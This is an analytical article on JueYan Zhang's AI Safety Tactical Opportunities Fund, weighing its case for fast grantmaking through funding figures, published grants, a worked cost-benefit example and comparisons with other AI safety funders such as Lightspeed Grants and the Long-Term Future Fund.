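# JueYan Zhang's case for speed and opportunism in AI safety funding

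## The fund and what Zhang has said about speed

JueYan Zhang is a grantmaker and philanthropic adviser in San Francisco who founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in September 2023 and runs it. The fund's selling point is speed. Its grants support AI safety, which is work to reduce the chance that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe. This work includes technical research on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, tests of their capabilities, and efforts to write workable rules for them.

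AISTOF is a modest fund by the standards of the field. Manifund, a platform where people post projects for donors to fund, keeps a running digest of who gives how much. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) at about $1 billion for 2026 and AISTOF at about $40 million. The case for giving to AISTOF therefore has to rest on timing rather than volume, meaning that some grants are worth much more this week than in three months and that Zhang can spot those grants and make them in time.

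Zhang has put very little of his case for speed and opportunism in writing. The written record consists of a three-line description of the fund, some notes on individual grants and a handful of forum comments, two of which are about bank accounts. The fuller arguments for speed come from other people and could easily be misattributed to Zhang, who has never published such a theory himself.

### Zhang's career

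Zhang spent ten years "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. He managed a hedge fund, according to Schmidt Sciences' biography *JueYan Zhang*. Schmidt Sciences is Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, and Zhang sits on the advisory board of its AI safety program. *Jueyan Zhang*, an entry in The Org's directory of company staff, lists him at the asset manager BlackRock with a systematic fixed income portfolio, which means bonds traded by quantitative rules. He has two degrees from Berkeley, in business administration and statistics.

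Zhang now chairs the investment committee of Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Founders Pledge's *JueYan Zhang* also lists him as a board member of the think tank Rethink Priorities and of two global health charities he helped to seed fund, Suvita and Family Empowerment Media. He goes by JueYan on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and writes in his profile there that he "built and led a 20-evaluator grants process". So he has first-hand experience of giving money away by committee, though AISTOF itself has roughly one employee.

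Zhang's role as a Speculator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is probably the closest to what he does at AISTOF. SFF mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A Speculator is a kind of regrantor, someone who holds a budget from a funder or platform and makes grants on their own judgment. SFF's main process collects applications and has a panel evaluate them. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) explains that about 40 Speculators each have a budget for making expedited grants outside that process. Their combined budget is about $20 million, up from $4 million at the start. AISTOF looks like a bigger version of the same idea, though Zhang has never called it that.

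His one post on the Forum, *Cash and FX management for EA organizations*, is about how charities handle money after they receive it. He had been helping grantees of several large funders manage their cash and foreign exchange, and thought the community was "quite bad at this". He estimated that spending 15 to 30 hours of staff time on his suggestions, the first of which is to have more than one bank, would be worth about as much to the median organisation as raising 5% more money. In a comment elsewhere on the site, he complained that the most common fault in the Forum's investing advice was "building castles in the sky", by which he meant theorising without talking to any investors. That view may make him less inclined to publish a theory of grantmaking, though this is only a guess.

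### How a pooled fund works, and some terms

AISTOF is a pooled fund, in which several donors combine their money and one manager chooses the grants. Suppose five people each want to give $500,000 a year to AI safety, but none of them has time to read proposals. If they give the $2.5 million to one manager, a researcher who needs $50,000 has to convince only that manager instead of approaching five busy donors, and the money is already available when the researcher applies. In exchange, the donors give up choosing individual grants and have to trust the manager's judgment.

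Many funders work in grant cycles, each a fixed sequence of application deadline, review, decision and payment. SFF, for example, closed applications for its 2026 main round on April 22 and published its recommendations on September 30, so a group that only learned in May that it needed money had missed the round.

Cycles often go together with program funding, which a funder plans over years around a chosen field or strategy, often through calls for proposals and renewals. One example is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs to fund research on keeping AI systems under human control. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff assessed all of them, shortlisted 101, and worked with the shortlisted teams on their plans and budgets. Expert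 reviewers and a moderation board then considered the full proposals and chose 60. AISTOF is one of the project's backers, though the amount it gave has not been published. So at least some of the fund's money goes through a process about as deliberate as any in the field.

A tactical grant, by contrast, is one that a funder makes outside any cycle because the opportunity will soon close. An older Manifund profile for Zhang lists a $3,000 grant for the visa fee of an American researcher with a temporary job offer from the same UK institute. The money would be useless if it arrived after the job's start date.

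Policy windows and bridge funding are two common kinds of time-limited opportunity for funders. A policy window is a limited period in which officials are open to outside advice or can still change a rule. If a government takes comments on a draft regulation for six weeks, a group whose grant arrives in week eight has missed the window. Bridge funding covers a gap until expected pay or a larger grant arrives. A charity with salaries due in July and a large grant due in September needs two months of funding by July.

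The closest Zhang comes to a general remark on speed under his own name is also about bridge funding. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, many groups that had been counting on money from its philanthropic arm were left short. Tallinn responded by doubling the Speculators' budgets. Zhang answered some questions about how this would work in the Forum thread *SFF is doubling speculation rapid grant budgets FTX grantees*. As far as he knew, SFF's main budget was not going up. The plan was to bring forward a larger share of the next round's money, which could "help smooth out consumption / help deal with acute needs". When someone asked whether individuals could apply, he said that SFF only funds charities and projects that charities host. He suggested Open Philanthropy among other places, but warned that it was "quite bandwidth-constrained at the moment".

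Those replies contain two ideas that a case for AISTOF would need. One is that the same dollars can do more good if they come sooner. The other is that a funder with plenty of money can still be slow because its staff are short of time. But Zhang was answering practical questions in an emergency, before AISTOF existed, and he didn't generalise from either point, so it would be a stretch to call this his argument for the fund.

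### "Structured to be fast"

The fund's Manifund account page, *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*, gives its purpose as reducing the probability and severity of catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The page describes the fund as "structured to be fast" and says its job is to catch new openings as the field changes, including in governance, technical alignment, and evaluations or audits. Governance here means laws, standards and the institutions that enforce them. Technical alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Evaluations and audits are tests of a system's abilities and safety, ideally done by someone other than the company that built it.

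This claim is about the fund's design, and a fund designed to be fast can still be slow in a month when its manager is travelling. The wording does give a reason for wanting speed, which is that the field keeps changing, so an opportunity nobody foresaw in January may matter in March. The word "including" makes the three areas examples, so Zhang can also fund work outside them.

A donor can't tell from this line how many days counts as fast, which funders Zhang is being compared with, or whether the time is counted to the decision or to the payment. The line also leaves out what Zhang skips, if anything, to save time, and how he handles requests that aren't urgent, such as an established group asking for a second year of support. Manifund's bulletin describes the fund more pointedly, as "focused on moving fast to fill time-sensitive gaps". "Gaps" implies that other funders would have left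 these projects without money, and AISTOF doesn't make that claim in its own description.

Zhang hasn't explained why the fund's structure would make it fast, but the likely reasons are that the donors have already paid in, one person decides, and there is no deadline to wait for.

### Money, staff and donors

The available figures come from different dates and count different things.

| Period | Amount | Where it comes from |
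|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to an unknown date | over $10 million raised, over $7 million disbursed | Schmidt Sciences, undated biography |
| September 2023 to 2026 | over $30 million raised, over 150 grants committed | the fund's own account page on Manifund |
| 2025 | about $15 million given | Manifund, an estimate |
| 2026 | $40 million expected | Manifund, from private communications |

Only the Schmidt Sciences biography gives a figure for money the fund has actually paid out. At that point, the fund had paid out very roughly 70% of what Zhang had raised, though both numbers are minimums. The same ratio today would be useful, because a fast fund shouldn't hold much idle cash without a reason, such as an emergency reserve. Figures for money "raised" and "committed" don't show how much is idle.

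The $40 million expected for 2026 is also more than the "over $30 million" that the fund says it has raised in three years. The $30 million figure may be out of date, new donors may have arrived in 2026, or the $40 million may include money that donors give directly on Zhang's advice rather than through the pool. Public information doesn't show which explanation is right.

Trace, a database of AI safety grants that Manifund also maintains, lists the fund as giving $15.0 million in 2025, $25.0 million in 2026 and $47 million in all. That total again exceeds what the fund reports raising. *Announcing Trace* explains that the database includes rough estimates where no public number exists, on the view that guesses are more helpful than nothing. Itemised grants make up only 9% of the total for AISTOF. That is about $4.2 million, close to the $4.6 million the fund has given to 46 projects through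 its Manifund account, so nearly everything else in the total is estimated. The 2025 figures in Trace and the bulletin match, but they aren't independent, since both come from Manifund.

An earlier version of the bulletin, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* on LessWrong, has a footnote that lists AISTOF as having raised $30 million over three years, with the amount deployed not reported. That works out to $10 million a year, but this is an average of money raised rather than given, and the gap between it and the newer $40 million figure mostly reflects a change in what Manifund knew. Together, the figures suggest that AISTOF gives somewhere in the low tens of millions of dollars a year and is growing, but they don't support a more exact estimate.

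AISTOF's staff count is more striking than its money. Manifund puts it at about one full-time employee, and the fund made more than 150 grants between September 2023 and November 2026, or about four a month. On the 2026 expectations, that one person would be responsible for $40 million, against about $13 million for each of the 75 people Manifund counts on AI safety at Coefficient Giving. Having no committee to convene must help with speed, but every grant also waits on the same person, who has duties on several boards and an investment committee. It's also fair to worry about whether one person can check four grants a month properly, though how much checking a grant needs depends a lot on its size.

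Less is public about the donors. A half-written profile of the fund describes them as people who give between $100,000 and $10 million a year. The profile is on the Notion site of Manifold Markets (2025), where Manifund's founder used to work. It dates from March 2025 and now carries a warning that it is very out of date. There is still no formal way to donate, and Manifund advises prospective donors to message Zhang on LinkedIn.

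### Asking for a grant

According to the same draft profile, grants in early 2025 began without an application. Zhang kept track of funding opportunities, and either he or the project might make contact first. AISafety.com's list of funders, *Funding* (2026), showed AISTOF as not accepting applications as of March 19, 2026. As of November 1, 2026, Manifund suggested that people seeking AISTOF money post a proposal on its own platform, and aistof.org led to a page with the words "Coming Soon".

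Turnaround time runs from a funder's first contact with an applicant to its decision, and excludes the time to payment. If a funder has an application form, applicants can make that contact whenever they like. With AISTOF, turnaround time starts when Zhang hears about a project, which could take months, or never happen, for someone outside his network. Even if he answered everyone within a week, the fund would still be slow in practice for a good researcher whom nobody had mentioned to him.

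Neither Zhang nor AISTOF has published a promised or average turnaround time. *Find funding fast*, a 2026 Manifund post, says that some AI safety funders take months to decide while others confirm in days, and ends by recommending two more funders "for their speediness". One is AISTOF, and the other is the Rapid Grants program of BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, which does publish its average decision time. Dozens of AISTOF's grants have gone through Manifund's platform, so Manifund is well placed to judge AISTOF's speed but isn't a neutral source.

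## The argument for fast grants and its costs

The full case for a fund like AISTOF probably runs something like this:

1. Some good opportunities expire.
2. A funder that works in fixed cycles can take longer to decide than those opportunities last.
3. The largest funder could make exceptions for urgent requests, but it is short of staff and will miss the small ones.
4. So a separate fund that decides quickly will make good grants that nobody else would have made.

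Zhang has come close to arguing for the first step, on the fund's Manifund page, which mentions "emerging opportunities", and for the third, in his 2022 remark about Open Philanthropy's bandwidth. He hasn't argued in public for the second or the fourth.

### Todd and Lightspeed Grants

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the staffing point most clearly in his December 2024 essay *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. He wrote that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from the foundation Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice. Todd thought Open Philanthropy could easily miss new organisations needing less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and grants that require speed, because it was "large and capacity constrained". He wanted smaller donors to act as "angel donors", who find promising groups early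 and pass them on to Open Philanthropy to scale up.

That essay mentions speed only briefly and is mostly about kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding. Todd didn't include AISTOF among the places he suggested giving to. His description is also two years old. He said the foundation had "20+" people working out where to donate, far fewer than Coefficient Giving now has on AI safety alone, and he expected others to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

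Lightspeed Grants made the more direct case for speed. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, launched it in June 2023 with Jaan Tallinn as the main funder. On its website, which Granted AI's *Exploratory Grants in AI Safety* reproduces, the program called speed "a key variable that often makes or breaks a project" and cited only the team's own experience of running projects as support.

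*Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) explained how slow funding does damage. Existing funders could take months to reply, often without updates. Donors also played "donor-chicken", each waiting to see whether another would pay first. Someone who wanted to run a small experiment might then face weeks or months of uncertainty, and might wait months more for money to continue if it succeeded. Lightspeed promised an application form that took one or two hours and a decision within 60 days. Applicants who needed an answer sooner could request a "venture grant" and get a reply in 14 days. SFF's Speculators made these grants from their own budgets.

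That arrangement put a fast route inside a slower process, which is a problem for the last step of the argument. Even if fast money is valuable, a separate fund doesn't have to provide it. SFF still has a fast route within its process, and the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* leaves Speculation Grants open even to applicants who miss the deadline. AISTOF adds something only where these other fast routes are unavailable or out of money.

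### What waiting costs

How much a delay matters depends on the kind of opportunity. If a good response to a six-week consultation on a draft rule takes three weeks to write, a funder has only three weeks to hear of the project, decide and pay. After that, the chance to change the draft is gone, and persuading officials to reopen a finished rule is usually much harder. The analysis might still be useful for the next rule.

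An employer that misses an urgent hire by waiting, say a candidate whose other offer expires on Friday, loses the difference in value between that person and the next best candidate, plus the months a new search takes. That loss could be large for a founding researcher and close to nothing for a post with several strong applicants. If the rival offer comes from another AI safety group, the field as a whole loses much less than the employer does.

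Bridge funding keeps an existing team together until a larger grant arrives. If salaries stop for two months, people take other jobs, and the group has to hire again when the grant comes. Some employees will start looking before the money runs out. But if the larger grant falls through, the funder has only paid to delay the team's closure.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the trade-off. A good grant adds 100 units of value, a bad one subtracts h, and 20% of requests are bad. Reviewers approve every good request and any bad ones they fail to catch.

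| | One week's review | Eight weeks' review |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests caught | half | three quarters |
| Opportunities that survive the wait | 95% | 40% |
| Average value per request | 76 − 0.095h | 32 − 0.02h |

With one week's review, good requests contribute 0.8 × 0.95 × 100 = 76, and bad requests that get funded subtract 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.95 × h = 0.095h, where h is the harm a bad grant does. With eight weeks' review, the figures are 32 and 0.02h. The one-week review gives the better net result unless h is above about 587, nearly six times the good that a good grant does.

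Suppose instead that 95% of the opportunities survive under either fast or slow review. Slow review then yields 76 − 0.0475h, which is better than fast review for any positive h. The reviewers are as accurate as before, so the case for speed here depends on opportunities expiring. If a funder rushes requests that could have waited, it only approves more bad ones.

The model slightly understates the case for speed, because it treats an opportunity as either intact or gone, while Habryka's complaint was partly that delay is harmful in itself. If h = 100, so that a bad grant does as much harm as a good one does good, and 95% of opportunities survive the wait, slow review scores 71.25 and fast review scores 66.5. That lead disappears if the seven extra weeks of waiting reduce the value of the good grants by a little over 6%.

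The original example gives no value to unspent money, a bigger omission that makes fast review look better. With h = 100 again, the fast funder makes about 86 grants out of 100 requests and the slow one makes 34, so the slow funder has more money left over. Slow review also produces more value per grant, at about 88 against 78. Fast review's higher total therefore matters most to a funder with money to spare and too few good requests, and much less to one that could spend its whole budget either way.

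AI safety funders have often had more good applications than money. Lightspeed received about 600 requests for some $150 million. Habryka thought $15 million to $20 million of that met his usual standard, but he expected to have only $5 million to $10 million to give. After evaluating for SFF, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he would have been happy to see his choices get vastly more money than the round had. The shortage may be easing, since employees of AI companies are expected to give away billions of dollars, but it weakens any argument that counts only the opportunities a slow funder misses.

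The model also omits staff time. A shorter review presumably takes fewer hours, which would let one person consider more requests. However, the model favors fast funders by assuming that reviewers never reject a good project. Habryka was fairly confident that Lightspeed could answer urgent applicants within 14 days, but he warned that this might mean rejecting many of them.

### Certainty about timing

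JJ Hepburn, who ran AI Safety Support, a group that helped people start work in the field, thinks certainty about timing matters more than speed. In Hepburn's view, an applicant who expects a decision in 30 days and gets it in 35 is worse off than one who expects it in 90 and gets it in 85. Knowing the average response time doesn't help much, because an applicant who has waited 35 days when the average is 30 still can't tell whether to send a reminder or make other plans. Hepburn would rather funders set a firm date that they can easily meet.

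One reason Hepburn cared about this was that AI Safety Support ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants, mostly in AI safety. Hepburn later learned that the LTFF was short of money too. A donor who could have paid for a year of AI Safety Support's work had held back, assuming that the LTFF's silence meant it had doubts. An honest email about the delay might have helped as much as a faster decision.

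The LTFF's side replied that a non-trivial fraction of its most valuable grants needed very short turnaround times, which are hard to provide with fixed rounds. That seems right. A decision reliably promised within 90 days is too late for an opportunity that closes on day 40, though knowing the date lets the applicant look elsewhere from day one. Hepburn more or less accepts this, and would run a fund with fixed rounds and leave urgent requests to someone else. So the objection counts less against a specialised fast fund than it first appears to. It does apply to AISTOF, which doesn't say how long its own decisions take, because applicants can't plan around even a quick funder without a date to expect.

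Lightspeed did reasonably well by this standard. It had told applicants to expect answers around the start of August, and in late July it emailed them a new date of August 14. Hepburn thought the decisions took longer than expected but that Lightspeed communicated well.

### Weaker checks

A funder who decides in a week has less time to call references, read earlier work or notice that a budget makes no sense, but a longer wait doesn't necessarily mean a longer review. According to Mowshowitz, SFF's evaluators in 2026 were supposed to spend 30 hours on a round with more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each if spread evenly. He spent more than that, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. Another evaluator from that year, in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), called the process slow and guessed that its decisions achieved probably over half the value that a better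 system could get from the same budget. If an eight-week review catches no more bad requests than a one-week review, the faster one does better in the worked example whenever the grants are worth making at all.

A fund that looks for gaps also risks backing projects that other funders had good reason to reject. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, an essay on choosing grants, describes this as a "winner's curse". If a project could have found money elsewhere and didn't, other funders may know something bad about it. The essay recommends asking them, which takes a phone call rather than eight weeks. Hepburn's story suggests checking whether they rejected the project or just haven't read the application, since only a rejection is evidence against it.

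Funders can also do some of the checking after a grant is made. Lightspeed planned to evaluate every venture grant at the end of the round, then raise or cut the budget of the person who made it. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) describes a similar rule for his new funding platform. If someone gives a project $10,000 straight away, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to it goes back into that person's budget. People whose quick grants keep failing the slower review would gradually run out of money to give. AISTOF hasn't published anything comparable.

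Later review helps much less with policy work, where harm is hard to undo. A weak research project mostly wastes its grant, but a clumsy campaign could turn an official against a whole set of ideas or help pass a bad rule, and cutting the grantmaker's budget the following year won't reverse either. In the example, h may be very large, and if it exceeds 800, the fast funder does worse than one who makes no grants.

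Policy grants can also take more work to check. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) lists work close to policy and non-partisan advocacy among the unusual grants that created legal or reputational risks for the LTFF's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many of these grants took disproportionate time. Some of the grants with the firmest deadlines may therefore also need the most careful checking.

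The best answer is probably to vet groups before they apply. A grantmaker who already knows a group well might need only one week to catch nine in ten bad requests. Fast review would then yield 76 − 0.019h in the original example and beat slow review at any h. But strangers with good projects would be less likely to get the money.

### Applicants who exaggerate

Offering quick money gives applicants a reason to say they need it quickly. Habryka notes that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, and a deadline is an obvious thing to exaggerate. In the Lightspeed round, which received about 600 requests, more than 200 applicants ticked the box that allowed venture grants. They weren't necessarily exaggerating, since ticking the box had no downside and Habryka had recommended the two-week option to people who weren't sure they would go ahead with their projects. Still,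 a funder that gives priority without asking for anything in return should expect many applicants to request it.

Lightspeed asked applicants to explain briefly why they wanted an urgent response. A funder can also check the explanation, since a deadline is often easier to verify than the quality of a project. The closing date of a government consultation is public, and a job offer usually has a date on it. The need for bridge funding is harder to verify, because the funder has to look at the group's accounts and ask whoever is supposed to send the larger grant. Even a real emergency might result from bad planning, in which case paying promptly could encourage more bad planning.

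### Fast funders that stop

Lightspeed gave away around $10 million in 2023, by Habryka's later estimate, and never ran a second round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's results page, Speculation Grants had already covered some of the money that Lightspeed recommended, so the fast route paid out before the main one. But running the round took about eight months of staff time, plus $20,000 honorariums for five evaluators, and Habryka thought he would need roughly $500,000 a year to keep going. Open Philanthropy had told him that it would fund only his team's work on LessWrong, and FTX was suing his organisation.

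So Lightspeed's end is better evidence about who pays for grantmaking than about whether quick decisions were bad. Lightcone Commons, which the same team launched in July 2026, charges a 3% platform fee. Habryka expected its first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, which would bring in $450,000 to $750,000 in fees, around what he had wanted for a whole year of Lightspeed.

Established funders close too. The LTFF started in 2017 and closed in 2026 because its managers wanted to do other things, with about $3.7 million still to give out. The risk still seems greater at AISTOF, where one person makes the decisions. Closure wouldn't affect someone who had already received money for a visa fee, but a new organisation counting on Zhang for a second year could have to look for bridge funding again if he takes another job.

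## What the published grants show

Zhang has publicly explained only a handful of grants. The clearest cases are grants to people who had an offer they couldn't easily afford to accept. His notes describe the obstacle each person faced, how he came to know them and why he thought the grant was worthwhile. They don't include when he first heard of each person or when he decided, so readers can't calculate a turnaround time from them.

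### People with an offer and no money to take it up

J is a doctoral student at a top American university. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) cited J's work in discussion papers for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting hosted by the British government in November 2023. DSIT then offered J a temporary post, where he would supply technical expertise and find out whether policy work suited him. Zhang described the costs in *Stipend to enable a US PhD student to move to the UK*. Pre-employment checks would leave J without pay for at least a month and a half after he arrived. DSIT wouldn't pay his airfare, subletting his home wouldn't cover all of his rent, and London is expensive.

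J received the full $13,000 he requested. Zhang heard about him from a DSIT affiliate whom he trusted from earlier work on secondments (temporary placements at another organisation). Zhang also trusted several of J's co-authors. He called the grant "high leverage" because DSIT was paying J's salary.

So a fairly small gift would help fill a post whose salary the government pays. The gift only makes a difference if J would have turned the job down without it and DSIT couldn't have found someone about as good. Zhang described the money problems as "credible blockers (or extreme anxiety increasers)", and if they only increased J's anxiety, J might have taken the job anyway. If there was a 50% chance of that, the fund in effect paid $26,000 for each additional person in such a post, which still looks cheap. At 90%, it paid $130,000, and a donor might reasonably prefer to fund something else.

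The $3,000 grant for a visa fee went to S, a researcher whom UK AISI (then called the UK AI Safety Institute) wanted for a team that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The institute couldn't sponsor a visa for such a short contract. S was referred to Zhang by an affiliate of the institute who had already referred some strong governance grants to him. Zhang did two reference checks and talked to S before deciding, which is a fair amount of checking for $3,000. He thought S would help the government build its own capacity to evaluate AI and make better-informed rules, and would gain experience for a later career in AI auditing.

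S's grant also provides the only direct evidence of hurry. Grantees normally start the process on Manifund themselves, but this time Zhang asked Manifund to act as fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money and passes it on to a person or project that isn't a charity. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, looked into S's work and agreed, for a 5% fee. He commented that the page had a one-sentence description because Zhang wanted the grant out "ASAP", and that Zhang had offered to write more later. Putting off the full description is a sensible way to save time, but it also means Zhang probably wrote up his reasons after the decision. Chen didn't say how many days the process took.

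S's grant dates from late 2023 or early 2024, judging by the age of Chen's comment. An old copy of Zhang's Manifund profile shows the same age for J's grant. Neither of Zhang's notes mentions AISTOF by name. The fund already existed by then, so the money probably came from it, but Zhang had other budgets too.

A third case, L's, is very similar, though Zhang's involvement is less certain. Manifund's *Visa fee support for Australian researcher to join a fellowship with Anthropic* lists $4,000 of costs, more than half for the health surcharge the UK adds to visa fees. Anthropic couldn't sponsor L's visa because the fellowship didn't count as employment, and an Anthropic employee made the referral. The reasoning is worded much like Zhang's, including the phrase "high leverage", but it isn't attributed to him or AISTOF. The leverage argument is also weaker here, because a company that can't sponsor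 a visa can often still reimburse the fee, and Anthropic could easily have afforded $4,000. A government department may have less freedom to make such payments.

### A quick decision about a long project

H needed much more money than J or S. A leading UK university had accepted H for a doctorate in computer science on how to give people equitable access to safe AI systems. H couldn't get a UK student loan and had a tight deadline to confirm enrolment. Applications to other funders were under way but might not succeed in time for the autumn start. Manifund lists first-year tuition of about £33,370, living costs of £24,420 and visa fees of £6,500. With a 1% currency fee, that comes to $87,543. The grant probably dates from the summer of 2025.

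Zhang met H through "trusted mutual contacts". H had worked with DSIT on AI risk assessment and held positions at several research institutes, including the AI governance institute GovAI. Zhang described the money problems as "real blockers", without the hedge he used for J. He called this a "high-leverage opportunity" too, but he must have meant it more loosely, since no employer was paying H a salary.

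H's case shows that a funder who decides quickly can still support slow research, so "tactical" needn't mean short. The university wanted an answer soon, but a doctorate takes at least three years. The grant seems to cover only the first year, which gives H about 12 months to apply to funders with ordinary cycles. That's a sensible way to divide the costs if one of those funders agrees. If none does, the money will run out about a third of the way through the doctorate, and Zhang will have to decide whether to make a second grant so that the first isn't wasted.

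About a year after Chen approved the grant, H marked the project as completed. This presumably refers to the funded year, since H can't have finished the doctorate by then. H posted nothing about the research results or who would pay for the next year.

### Support with no visible deadline

AISTOF also supports work that doesn't look urgent. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a European think tank that tries to help the EU anticipate and govern the effects of new technology. CFG's *Funding principles* lists AISTOF as a supporter of one programme, "Transatlantic", without giving a sum or date. CFG's two founding donors had already covered its baseline costs for five years, so it didn't need AISTOF's money to survive. The programme may still have needed money quickly, perhaps to hire someone or pay for an event, but the list of supporters doesn't show whether it did.

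The Alignment Project reviews applications in stages, which makes it an even odder fit for a fund built around speed. UK AISI launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a group of backers, and AISTOF joined later with a second group. According to UK AISI, £12 million in new funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, brought the total to £27 million. The remaining £6.4 million or so came from AISTOF, the four other new backers and any earlier backers who gave more, so AISTOF gave at most that amount.

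UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million for the 2025 grants, and the average across the 60 projects works out at about £450,000. Joining may have appealed to Zhang because UK AISI's staff and outside reviewers vet the projects, which a fund with about one employee could not do at that scale. His decision to join could have taken an afternoon or months of talks.

Formal rounds have timing problems too. When UK AISI announced the 60 grants, it expected to open another round that summer. It has since closed applications and now thinks a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, though it plans other academic grants. A researcher waiting for the second round would have to look elsewhere, possibly to a fund like AISTOF.

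Neuronpedia is the AISTOF grantee with the clearest known success. It began as an idea for a game and now makes open-source tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use them. *Regranting in 2026* lists AISTOF among Neuronpedia's later funders, alongside the LTFF, SFF and Superalignment Fast Grants, a program that OpenAI ran. With at least three other funders, it's hard to credit AISTOF with much of the success, unless its money came when theirs hadn't. No date or amount for the grant is available to check that.

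None of these grants is known to have been bridge funding for an organisation or tied to a particular bill or consultation. J's stipend was bridge funding, but for one person. The best arguments for speed in policy work therefore have no known example from AISTOF.

### Selection through trusted contacts

The people who referred J, S and L all had ties to the organisation that wanted to hire them. Those ties are useful to a grantmaker in a hurry, because someone close to DSIT can confirm that the pay gap is real and has probably heard what colleagues think of the candidate. But that person would also like the hire to go through and has little reason to mention a runner-up who could start without a grant. Zhang's checks with other people, such as S's references, partly deal with this problem.

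Other institutions had also done much of the selection. DSIT and UK AISI had chosen J and S for jobs, and a university had admitted H. Zhang mainly had to judge whether the obstacle was real and whether the work mattered, which takes far less time than judging an unknown researcher. A quick decision is therefore easier to defend in these cases than for a new organisation that nobody had examined. A mistake would also have done little damage. If S had been a poor evaluator, the institute would have had a weak contractor for a short time.

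Several of the grants have connections to the British government. J went to DSIT, S went to UK AISI, which is part of DSIT, H had worked with DSIT, and UK AISI runs the Alignment Project. This may be deliberate. Zhang called both DSIT and UK AISI key institutions and described the grants to J and S as part of his support for secondments, so he seems to have picked that area before he met either of them. Or his contacts may work there and tell him about their colleagues. Funding a researcher with the same visa problem and an offer from Japan's AI safety institute might have been just as good a use of $3,000, but that researcher would have needed to know someone who knew Zhang.

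### Grantees without names

J, S, H and L are all known only by a letter, which is unusual on Manifund, which describes its platform as one "where everything is public". When Chen approved H's grant, he wrote that Manifund generally prefers not to keep identities private, but that he had corroborated the details with Zhang and considered H a promising candidate. He agreed that a pseudonym was reasonable "in this situation", but didn't say why.

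Chen also wondered whether Manifund should charge more for future pseudonymous grants, perhaps 20% instead of its standard 5%, to cover the extra cost. On a grant the size of H's, the fee would rise from about $4,400 to $17,500. That seems steep for checking one person's story, but it would discourage people from asking for secrecy without a good reason.

There are decent reasons to leave names out. Few people want a public page about their rent and their anxiety, and someone starting a government job may prefer not to appear in a database of AI safety grants. But J and S were joining public bodies that work on AI policy and testing, and the public has some interest in knowing when a private fund with its own aims helps place people there. Calling this buying influence would be an exaggeration, since the sums were small and the government paid the salaries. Telling the employers about the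 grants would partly address the concern, and they may well have known already, since people close to them made the referrals.

Pseudonyms also make it harder to learn from the grants. Anyone can look up what Neuronpedia has built since AISTOF supported it, but only the few people who know who J and S are can check whether J stayed in policy or whether S's evaluations were good.

### The grants nobody can see

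AISTOF has given $4,602,568 to 46 projects through its Manifund account, an average of about $100,000 each. Manifund counts 17 grants worth $1.75 million in 2025 and 28 worth $2.77 million in 2026, up to November 1. J, S and H together received $103,543, which is about 2% of the account's total even if all three grants belong to it. H's grant was close to the average size. J's and S's were far smaller, and paying visa fees is not AISTOF's main activity.

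Roughly 100 of the fund's 150 or more grants went through channels other than Manifund, and they may well differ from the ones listed there. An individual like S needs a fiscal sponsor, while an established charity can usually take the money directly, so Manifund's list probably contains too many individuals and too few organisations to be representative. The other grants may also be larger. If AISTOF had committed exactly the $30 million it says it has raised, across 150 grants, the ones outside Manifund would average about $244,000. This is only a rough guess, because the $30 million and the 150 are both minimums. Trace has just 49 records for AISTOF, too few to cover the missing grants.

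The published cases are also all grants that Zhang decided to make. He hasn't published a list of requests he turned down, or of grants he now thinks were mistakes, and the public pages don't show what share of referrals the fund accepted. There is no record of anyone who asked AISTOF for the same help as J and S, didn't get it, and took the job anyway. A few such people would be the best available check on whether J and S needed the money.

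## How fast other funders decide

The claim that other funders are too slow for urgent grants was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. Several funders have since published decision times of days or weeks, and the largest one has shortened its process. Most of these figures are promised times, though, and few funders report how long their decisions took.

### The Long-Term Future Fund in 2023

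The LTFF, which kept JJ Hepburn's group waiting, is the best documented case of delay. Its departing chair, Asya Bergal, reported in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the median response took 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. The mean over the fund's life was 54 days, though she called that number very unstable. The fund's website promised an answer within eight weeks, so a typical applicant heard back in time, but a small number waited far longer. Bergal also admitted that the fund couldn't reliably answer time-sensitive applications before their deadlines.

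In a comment on the fund's payout report, Bergal, Linchuan Zhang and colleagues' *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one applicant said they had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. The fund apologised for the delay and for missing the emails. It had also put roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its bar on hold because it didn't know how much money it would have, so quicker reviewing wouldn't have helped those projects much.

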